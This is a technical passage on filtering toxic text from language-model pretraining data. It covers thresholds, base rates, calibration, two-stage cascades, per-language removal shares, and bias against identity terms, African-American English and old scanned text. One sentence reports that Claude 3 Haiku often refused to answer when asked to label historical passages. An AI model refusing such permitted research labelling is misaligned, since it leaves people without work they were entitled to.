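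The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. To keep false flags to 1% of 20-chunk pages, again assuming independent errors, the builder would need a false-positive rate of 0.05% per chunk, a tenth of the earlier rate, and a threshold that high would miss many toxic chunks. Another remedy is to flag a page only if at least two chunks pass the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% per chunk, this rule would falsely flag just 0.45% of harmless 20-chunk pages. However, it would miss pages whose abuse fits into one chunk, and it helps much less if the errors cluster.

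Taking the highest score raises recall on pages that are toxic throughout. If a page has three toxic chunks and the classifier has an independent 60% chance of catching each, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one.

### Precision when toxic pages are rare

How much these false positives matter depends on the base rate. Precision follows from three numbers:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

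Suppose 2% of 10,000 pages are toxic, close to the 2.1% that Mendu and colleagues estimated for C4. A filter with 80% recall that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would flag 160 of the 200 toxic pages and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its precision would be 160 ÷ 258, or 62%. If only 0.5% of the pages were toxic, the same filter's precision would be 29%.

A filter that scores chunks well can still do badly on whole pages. Suppose the filter in this example scores each page by the highest of its 20 chunk scores and has a false-positive rate of 9.5% per page instead of 1%. If recall stays at 80%, precision falls to 15%, so about six of every seven pages the filter removes are harmless.

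The base rate also affects which threshold looks best. Many builders choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on labelled examples. A loose threshold with 90% recall and 5% false positives has a higher F1 than a strict one with 70% recall and 0.5% false positives when toxic documents are common, but a lower F1 when they are rare.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on a half-toxic sample | 0.92 | 0.82 |
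| F1 at a base rate of 2% | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Precision at a base rate of 2% | 27% | 74% |

A builder who tuned the filter on a balanced set would pick the loose threshold, and nearly three quarters of the pages the filter removed from the corpus would be harmless. Builders with only a balanced set can weight the results to match the corpus's base rate.

Even with a representative set, the threshold with the highest F1 is not necessarily the right one. *DETER* reports two thresholds for the same medical classifier. The first maximizes F1 on a development set and gives an F1 of 0.78 on the test set. The AUC there is 0.98, so a good ranking does not guarantee a comparably high F1. To choose the documents the model should be trained against, the researchers instead took the highest-scoring ones up to 5% of the corpus's tokens, which put the second threshold at 0.75. They wanted high precision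 because each ordinary document caught by mistake would damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

That trade-off is milder for toxicity filters applied to pretraining data. A developer with far more text than the model needs can accept losing some harmless pages, as long as they are not concentrated in one dialect or subject. A developer working in a language with little web text has less to spare.

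### What a score of 0.7 means

Published descriptions of Perspective seem to disagree about whether its toxicity scores can be read as probabilities when setting a threshold. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, meaning that a score is intended to reflect the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, noting that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, so they do not match how common toxic text is in any real corpus.

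Both descriptions can be right. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a half-toxic sample, so that 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic. The odds of toxicity at that score are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. In a corpus where only 2% of pages are toxic, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 0.02 to 0.98, or 0.0204, instead of 1. Multiplying the two gives

2.33 × 0.0204 = 0.048

which corresponds to a probability of 0.048 ÷ 1.048, or about 4.5%. A page that scores 0.7 is more than twice as likely to be toxic as a random page, but it is still almost certainly harmless. The same calculation gives 16% for a score of 0.9, and a page has to score 0.98 before it is as likely to be toxic as not.

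These are the chances for pages at exactly that score. Precision at a threshold of 0.7 would be higher than 4.5%, because the filter also removes pages that score 0.9 or 0.99.

The correction assumes that toxic and harmless web pages resemble those in the calibration sample and differ only in how common they are. This is doubtful for a tool calibrated on comments. Product pages and recipes are probably easier to recognise as harmless than sarcastic comments are. If toxic pages are as recognisable as toxic comments, a page with a given score would then be more likely to be toxic than the formula suggests. Medical and historical pages could have the opposite effect.

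Welbl and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of text written by a language model, and the share of raters who called a text toxic rose with the score. This shows that a filter can use the scores to rank texts, but not that 70% of raters would call a web page toxic if it scored 0.7. The base rate may also partly explain why, in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher were toxic.

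A threshold can therefore be reasonable even if it looks strange. *Deep Ignorance*, which used a classifier to detect biology related to weapons, chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the documents in the last part of the training data. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. Read as a probability, 0.0105 would mean deleting documents with a 1% chance of being dangerous.

Low thresholds need particular care because so many pages have low scores. When Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 for their training experiments, a threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of the documents, 0.1 removed 43% and 0.05 removed 78%. If Mendu and colleagues are right that about 2.1% of C4 is toxic, at least 86% of what the 0.2 threshold removed was harmless. That share would probably be higher under Perspective's definition of toxicity, which is narrower than theirs.

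### Passing doubtful pages to a costlier model

A builder can avoid relying on one threshold by using a fast classifier for the easy pages and a slower, more accurate model for the rest. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing the data used to train models after pretraining. Detoxify first scores a text on six kinds of toxicity, and CuratorKIT takes the highest score. In its example settings, CuratorKIT accepts the text if that score is below 0.1 and rejects it if the score is above 0.5. It can send anything in between to a large language model for a second check.

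This arrangement saves money, but it depends on Detoxify's high scores being reliable. Detoxify scores profanity as toxic regardless of intent, so a court transcript full of swearing could score above 0.5 and never be sent to the language model, which might have classified it correctly as topical text. For clinical, legal and social-science text, Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise raising the lower threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. This avoids some unnecessary language model calls, but harmless texts that score above 0.5 still bypass the language model.

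Alternatively, the first stage can accept pages but never reject them. The block list in *Deep Ignorance* accepted documents that contained fewer than two of its 6,178 technical terms and sent the rest to ModernBERT. On a test set that included web documents, the list flagged 98% of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but these made up only 44% of the documents it flagged. That balance suits a first stage, because the second stage can correct false positives but never receives the documents the first stage missed. Used alone, the block list would have removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. With ModernBERT behind it at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.9%, so about nine in ten of the flagged documents stayed in.

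Suppose a toxicity filter processes a million pages, of which 20,000 are toxic. The first model, which needs little compute, flags 95% of the toxic pages and 5% of the harmless ones. The second model, which needs more, checks only the flagged pages. It confirms 85% of the toxic pages it receives and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Toxic pages | Harmless pages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
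| In the corpus | 20,000 | 980,000 | |
| Flagged by the cheap model | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| Confirmed by the costly model | 16,150 | 4,900 | 77% |

The second model has to process only 6.8% of the pages, and precision rises from 28% to 77%. Recall falls from 95% to 81%, because a toxic page is now removed only if both models flag it. The weak point of the calculation is the second model's 10% error rate, because harmless pages that the first model wrongly flags are harder to classify than average. A model that wrongly flags 10% of random harmless pages might wrongly flag far more of these. The builder should therefore test the second model on pages that the first has flagged.

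For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 on their test documents, at 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They scanned the corpus with a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reached 0.94.

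Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the prompted Sonnet. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the trained models' knowledge of weapons, as intended, but the two-step filter slightly increased it. They suggest that the test documents may explain this. A language model had written all of them, answering questions about weapons for the harmful documents and ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. Real web pages are messier, so the prompted model's higher score on that test was weak evidence of how well it would filter a corpus. The result covers only one prompt and one kind of harm, and a second stage may still work well for toxicity, but a better test score does not guarantee that a model will improve the filter.

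Preparing a classifier can take more computation than running it. In *Deep Ignorance*, more than two thirds of the filter's total computation went into having Llama models label documents and write extra training examples for the classifier. Scanning the training data with ModernBERT, the filter's second stage, took less than a third.

### Dolma's rule: delete the sentence

Dolma scored each sentence with its two fastText classifiers, deleted only the sentences above the threshold, and kept the rest of the page. It therefore didn't need to combine sentence scores into a score for the whole page.

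If the filter deletes only the flagged sentences, a false positive removes one sentence instead of a whole page, and long documents are no more at risk than short ones. But the classifier judges each sentence without the sentences around it. A racist essay written in polite sentences would survive almost intact, while a historian's article could lose its quotations and keep the commentary on them. In a discussion thread, the filter may remove an insult but keep the reply to it.

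*Dolma* compares two thresholds, which are far apart because most sentences score close to 0 or close to 1. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004, meant to remove anything even slightly toxic, removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. About a quarter of the text therefore scored between 0.0004 and 0.4, and probably little of it was abusive. Even the 0.4 threshold probably removed a good deal of harmless text. If 2% of sentences were abusive, a filter that removed 5.5% could not have a precision above 36%.

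The builders kept the threshold of 0.4, although small test models did better with the stricter one, because they needed enough text for a corpus of three trillion tokens. This was a practical reason, unrelated to how toxic a sentence scoring 0.4 is. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates overlapped very little, so together they removed more text than the builders had expected. For later versions, they planned to start from more of Common Crawl and filter more strictly.

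### Apertus's rule: remove 5% in each language

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Apertus filter, which removed the 5% of web documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The developers used examples labelled with separate scores in five categories: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, bias about religion, bias about ability, and violence and abuse. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero in any category. For Chinese, they added a set of comments labelled for sexism. They trained each language's classifier on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples.

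Because the training sets were half toxic, the scores are poor estimates of how likely a web page is to be toxic. They also may not be comparable between languages, since each classifier learned from different examples. A score of 0.7 could be common for harmless Polish pages and rare for harmless Dutch ones. Removing a fixed share of each language's pages avoids this problem because it depends only on how pages rank within that language. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so one threshold for all languages would remove too much German text.

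Removing the same share of documents from every language assumes that toxic documents are equally common in each. If 2% of the documents in one language are toxic and 10% in another, no single share removes exactly the toxic documents from both, even if both classifiers rank every toxic document above every harmless one.

| Per 1,000 documents | Language with 2% toxic | Language with 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|
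| Toxic documents before filtering | 20 | 100 |
| Toxic documents removed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless documents removed | 30 | 0 |
| Toxic share of what remains | 0% | 5.3% |

The filter removes 30 harmless documents from the cleaner language and leaves half of the toxic documents in the other. Real classifiers would remove some harmless documents and leave some toxic ones in both languages.

The builder could instead choose a different share for each language, after having people label a random sample of its pages. A sample of 1,000 pages can be enough. If the true base rate is 2%, the estimate would usually fall between about 1% and 3%, which distinguishes the language from one with a rate of 10%. Labelling some pages just above and below the proposed threshold would also help. If most pages just above it are harmless, the filter is removing too much, even if its overall precision looks acceptable.

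The share of documents removed can also differ from the share of text removed. If longer documents tend to get higher scores, removing 5% of the documents removes more than 5% of the tokens. *DETER* avoids this ambiguity by measuring its 5% in tokens.

The 5% rule covered only part of Apertus's training data. The developers did not apply it to code, mathematics or two large English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because a classifier had already selected those two for educational value. For the larger Apertus model, FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion of 15 trillion training tokens, so none of that text went through the toxicity filter. An educational page is less likely to be abusive than a random one, but a classifier for educational value does not measure abuse. The filter also covered only nine of the more than 1,800 languages in the training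 data.

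## Errors on text by and about particular groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless pages may flag a much higher share of those that mention gay people or use African-American English, and may miss most of the hateful pages about disabled people.

### How a harmless word raises the score

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, explain how one of these errors arises. An early classifier at Jigsaw, where they worked, was trained on Wikipedia comments and gave sentences like "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" must have been toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005).

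Training favours anything that helps to predict the label, and in this data the word "gay" multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by about 13. In a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, a weight reflecting those odds would raise a score of 0.1 to almost 0.6, and "I am a gay man" has few other words to lower it again. Jigsaw's classifier was a neural network that could in principle use context, but it was trained on too few harmless comments containing "gay" to learn when to ignore the word. This error is known as identity-term bias.

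To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless texts containing the affected words, until texts containing each word were toxic at the same rate as the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the added texts from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 samples confirmed this for 99.5%. Based on the published frequencies, about 640 of the 127,820 training comments contained "gay" and about 370 of those were toxic, so this word alone would have needed about 3,200 harmless examples.

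The test of the remedy used 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting about 50 identity words into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". It measured the gap between each word's false-positive rate and the overall rate, and the remedy reduced the sum of these gaps by 29%. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia texts instead increased the sum slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of text, not the amount. The classifier's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.959, compared with 0.960 before). However, most of the total gap remained, and the remedy only helps with words that the builder thinks to list.

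### Subgroup accuracy, with a worked example

False-positive rates depend on the threshold used to flag text. Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, proposed measures that don't depend on a threshold. They are based on AUC, the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one. Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless texts that both mention a given group. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic texts that don't mention the group with harmless texts that do, and a low value suggests false positives. BNSP AUC compares toxic texts that mention the group with harmless texts that don't, and a low value suggests false negatives.

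Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

Among the comments that mention gay people, every toxic one outscores every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the three toxic comments in the bottom row with the three harmless ones in the top row, which makes nine pairs. The comment at 0.60 outscores one of the harmless comments, the one at 0.70 outscores two and the one at 0.80 outscores all three, so the BPSN AUC is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. The AUC for all twelve comments is high, at 33 ÷ 36, or 0.92, but a threshold of 0.55, which catches all six toxic comments, also flags two of the three harmless comments about gay people and none of the other harmless ones.

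Perspective's first toxicity model had this problem. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both "gay" and "homosexual", but its BPSN AUC was only 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". At 0.43, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later model trained with Dixon and colleagues' remedy had BPSN AUCs of 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

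Results on real comments were less encouraging. The later model was better than the first on most measures for comments of under 100 characters, where the team had added the most harmless examples, but the two models were much closer when comments of all lengths were included. Results for groups for which the team had added no examples, such as black and Asian people, did not improve even on short comments. Most web pages are far longer than 100 characters, so a builder who uses this remedy should add harmless pages of realistic length and test the classifier on pages too.

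A model can have a good BPSN AUC for a word and still tend to score harmless text with that word higher than other harmless text. On the template sentences, the later model had a perfect BPSN AUC of 1.0 for "black", yet another of the measures implies that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence without it about 82% of the time. This does no damage if the threshold is above the scores of all the harmless sentences. But filters for pretraining data often use very low thresholds or remove a fixed share of documents, and either choice could remove harmless text that mentions black people ahead of other harmless text.

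### African-American English

A writer's dialect can raise a text's toxicity score even if the text doesn't mention any group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of equivalent phrases on Perspective in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95, although speakers of African-American English understand the second phrase as harmless.

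The researchers looked for the cause in two collections of tweets that crowd-workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model of how word use on Twitter varies with an area's racial and ethnic makeup. In both collections, tweets that resembled African-American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection.

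| Error on held-out tweets | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: inoffensive tweet classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: other tweet classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: hateful, abusive or spam tweet classified as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The last row shows the opposite error: the classifier missed a far larger share of the bad tweets in White-aligned English than in African-American English. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. The first classifier was more accurate on African-American English than on White-aligned English (94.3% compared with 87.5%), presumably because raters had labeled most of the African-American English tweets offensive and the classifier usually did the same.

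These error rates treat the raters' labels as correct, so they don't count harmless tweets that the raters mislabelled. The data are also unusual, since the first collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database. The gap was smaller on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. For these tweets, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 20% when the writer was African American and 13.5% when the writer was white. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and also found systematic racial bias in all of them.

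Telling raters a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race can reduce the problem in the labels themselves. Sap and colleagues had crowd-workers rate 1,351 tweets and gave some of them one of these two pieces of information. Raters who had neither judged that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure was 33.1% when raters saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the likely race. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have answered more generously to avoid seeming prejudiced. A builder could give similar information to people who label web pages, but an automatic dialect estimate will sometimes be wrong.

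### What C4's word list removed

Word lists can have the same effect, even though they are not trained. Dodge and colleagues applied the same dialect model to versions of C4 from before and after its builders removed every page containing a listed word. The filter removed 42% of the pages in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

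Pages in African-American English were rare even before filtering, and they made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. By these figures, the list removed about 185,000 of them and left about 255,000. It removed over 20 million pages in White-aligned English but left more than 350 million.

The 42% figure is rough, because the dialect model was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages. It is also partly circular. C4's list includes a spelling of the n-word that is common in African-American English, so that word can lead the model to assign a page to the dialect and also cause the filter to remove it. Removing such pages would still be a loss if they are harmless, but the figure may be a poor guide to how often the filter removes pages in the dialect that don't use such words.

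Dodge and colleagues also checked mentions of 22 identities, spanning gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a random sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore ones the builders had meant to remove, but a filter that is wrong about a third of the pages it removes on a subject can still badly damage coverage of it. Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to build web corpora at all.

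### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs, and their members may use these words with pride or affection. Whether such a word is offensive depends partly on who uses it, which is often unclear from a web page.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested newer tools on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the affected community. They compared these labels with the judgements of four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems: OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They also included Perspective as an older point of comparison. No system reliably agreed with the community raters, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The systems built for moderation performed about as well as the general-purpose models.

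Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions affected only systems that take their policy from the prompt, and they changed those systems' stated reasons more than their decisions. Adding a sentence about reclaimed slurs to the rubric a language model uses to label pages therefore may not solve the problem.

The test may overstate the systems' failings. The community raters were asked to suppose that the post's author belonged to the group. A tool given only the post lacks this information, and for a real web page it may not be true. For some moderation systems, the researchers also had to count any flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although a post can break a rule for another reason.

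### The audit of five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann and colleagues) audited five services between March and August 2024: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, the predecessor of Azure AI Content Safety. The four test datasets were in English, and each had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows two of them, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. The hate in Civil Comments is mostly overt, while ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contains sentences that demean a group without using slurs.

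| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

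OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% is probably a mistake, since the accuracy published beside it (70.3%) implies that the service missed about 54%. Perspective rarely flagged harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones in ToxiGen. Its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the texts it missed but also produced more false positives.

The services over-flagged harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. The services missed abuse of disabled, Asian and Latino people most often. They also missed indirect hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people, so both kinds of error affected this group.

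Both errors are to be expected from a tool that relies on identity words, since it would score harmless text containing them too high and hateful text avoiding them too low. To isolate the effect, Hartmann and colleagues replaced only the minority term in each sentence with the matching majority term. In harmless sentences, LGBTQIA+ terms raised the score in every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. Latino terms usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the least biased on this test.

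The team also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and estimated which words had driven each score. Neutral sentences containing an identity word made up 27% of the Azure tool's false positives, but only 6% of Perspective's. Between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives were counter-speech, in which someone objects to hatred and often repeats it. Indirect hate made up 19% to 28% of the false negatives. The team disagreed with the dataset's labels on 13% of Perspective's false positives, which they considered hateful after all, so the published error rates are somewhat too high.

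Some of the comparisons between groups use pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues introduced. It is the AUC on a mixture of texts about one group and texts from the whole dataset. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later warned that this measure can hide bias unless the mix of toxic and harmless texts is carefully controlled. Hartmann and colleagues balanced the texts within each group, which should limit this problem, and their word-swapping test doesn't use pinned AUC.

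### Filters and mentions of named people

These tests used comments, tweets and made-up sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier instead ran filters on Common Crawl and counted which people's names disappeared.

They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers filter harmful text. They sorted the methods into eight types: using only trusted sources, choosing pages through signals such as Reddit votes, quality filters, toxicity classifiers, word lists and other rules, lists of blocked addresses, human involvement, and unspecified "safety policies". They list only four models or model families under toxicity classifiers: Qwen, Gemma, OLMo (trained on Dolma) and Yi-Lightning. For ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no method mentioned. Newer reports tend to be vaguer than those from just after 2021, when the harms of web data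 were a prominent topic. Dolma's builders, unusually, tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 crawl. They used software to find people's names in the text and match them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to get each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The researchers applied seven filters to the samples: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. These included C4's word list and Dolma's fastText classifier. Perspective and profanity-check, a small open classifier once used on the Pile, flagged sentences that scored at least 0.8.

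| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions per sample before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Removed by C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Removed by the Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Removed by Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Removed by fastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
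| Removed by profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Removed by the quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Removed by the quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The difference was clear for C4's list, fastText and profanity-check, but negligible for Perspective. Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women. The paper's statement that women are always the most affected is therefore too strong.

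The effect on the corpus is small. C4's list, which had the largest effect of the five, would reduce women's share of mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The quality filters removed far more text and would increase women's share, to nearly 25% with the OpenWebText filter.

Some of the removals were probably what someone building a dataset would want. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. The men's most common occupations hardly changed. Other removals look like plain errors. The most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "married to" and "of white", so a sentence about someone's marriage could count as hate speech. One of the most frequent matches for C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's first name and may have inflated the figures for men.

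The three classifiers also flagged quite different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and fastText flagged 77% of them, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged.

The two quality filters kept most of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and a larger share of the flagged ones (93.5% according to the paper's text, 90.5% according to a table). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

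The study measures which people the filters remove from the corpus. It does not measure how often the filters are wrong, because nobody checked whether the flagged sentences were toxic. It also covers only named people with a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western men. It would therefore miss a page about Muslims or gay people in general unless the page named someone, and it would miss a forum post by an unknown writer in African-American English.

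## Errors on particular kinds of text and languages

Toxicity classifiers also make errors on particular kinds of text, regardless of who wrote it or who it is about. Most were trained on short, modern comments in English, while a pretraining corpus contains news, medical advice, novels, court records and old books in many languages. This difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it scores is called domain mismatch.

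A mismatch between a classifier's training data and the text it filters causes errors in two ways. First, the same word can be used differently. In a comment, "kill" may well be part of a threat, but in a newspaper it is usually part of a report. Second, text unlike anything in the training data can get an almost arbitrary score, because training only adjusts scores on the examples it includes.

| Kind of text | Example | Usual error | What a builder would notice |
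|---|---|---|---|
| News | A report of a man cutting his mother's throat | False positive | News sites make up far more of the flagged pages than of the corpus |
| Medical advice | A leaflet on asking a friend about suicidal thoughts | False positive | Many flagged pages come from hospitals and charities |
| Fiction | A villain's threat in a novel | False positive | One line of dialogue causes a whole book's high score |
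| Court records | A judgment that quotes a threatening letter | False positive | The flagged passages are mostly quotations |
| Old books | A Bible passage about food laws | False positive | High scores cluster in text with old spelling or scanning errors |
| Old books | An essay on racial inferiority in formal prose | False negative | Readers find prejudice in a sample of low-scoring pages |

The throat-cutting report and the Bible passage are real cases from *Toxicity of the Commons*, and both scored 0.99. The other examples are illustrations.

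### Old, scanned text

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues set out to filter part of Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright text. Most of it comes from 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. Optical character recognition (OCR) software had converted images of the pages into text and misread many letters.

The team first tried an existing classifier built for modern web text and looked at passages with extremely high toxicity scores. One page combined advice on managing workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a notice about the census. The team attributed its high score to the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army", neither of which was hostile in context. A Bible passage also scored high although it contained no violence, possibly because of its archaic language. A French text full of capital letters and garbled accents, about the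 inscription on a church bell, scored 0.97.

These passages show how the classifier fails but not how often, because the team chose them for their high scores. The bell inscription is in French, in capitals and badly scanned. A builder could find out which of these unusual features matters by changing the text to lower case, correcting the accents and translating it, and rescoring it after each change.

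Classifiers also miss toxic text, and these errors are harder to see than false positives because a builder who reads only the flagged pages will not find them. The team's announcement, *Detoxifying the Commons*, points out that most classifiers never learned to recognise kinds of prejudice that were common in past centuries.

### Two million labels

The team decided to train a classifier on the corpus itself. They took 2 million samples from 13 collections in nine languages, including Latin, and had a language model score each sample for the same five kinds of harm as the Apertus filter (four kinds of bias, plus violence and abuse). A text scores 0 if it mentions stereotypes or violence objectively or not at all, 1 if it implies a bias or hints at violence, 2 if it clearly expresses a bias without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence.

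People labelled only about 15 passages, ignoring slurs so that the scores would reflect what a passage claims rather than its wording. The team compared these labels with those of three models. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to answer or gave scores that were too high, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 agreed best with the human labels, so the team used it for all 2 million samples. Fifteen passages are enough to rule out an unsuitable model, but far too few to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

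Violence was a particular problem. One hand-labelled passage is a woman's account, apparently testimony, of the night a baby was found in a yard. The annotators gave it a 1 for violence but noted that it did not promote violence. The scale's definition of 0 seems to fit it better. Llama was also very sensitive to any description of a violent event. The labels therefore contain a milder form of the error that led the team to build a new classifier.

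### Celadon's design and accuracy

Celadon is a DeBERTa encoder of about 140 million parameters with five small output layers, one for each kind of harm. Each layer assigns a score from 0 to 3. The team trained it on about 641,000 of the samples.

During training, the loss gives each of the four scores a weight that depends on recent mistakes:

weight of score i = 4 × log(1 + errors on i) ÷ (sum of log(1 + errors) over all four scores)

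The errors on a score are the texts that wrongly received it plus those that should have received it but did not. Suppose Celadon makes 9,999 errors on score 0, 999 each on scores 1 and 2, and 99 on score 3. In base 10, the logarithms are 4, 3, 3 and 2, so the weights are 1.33, 1, 1 and 0.67. The formula uses error counts, not error rates, so a rare score can get a low weight even if Celadon usually gets it wrong. Weighting each score by its rarity, a more common remedy for unbalanced data, would give rare scores higher weights.

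| Kind of harm | Training samples with a score of 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Ability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

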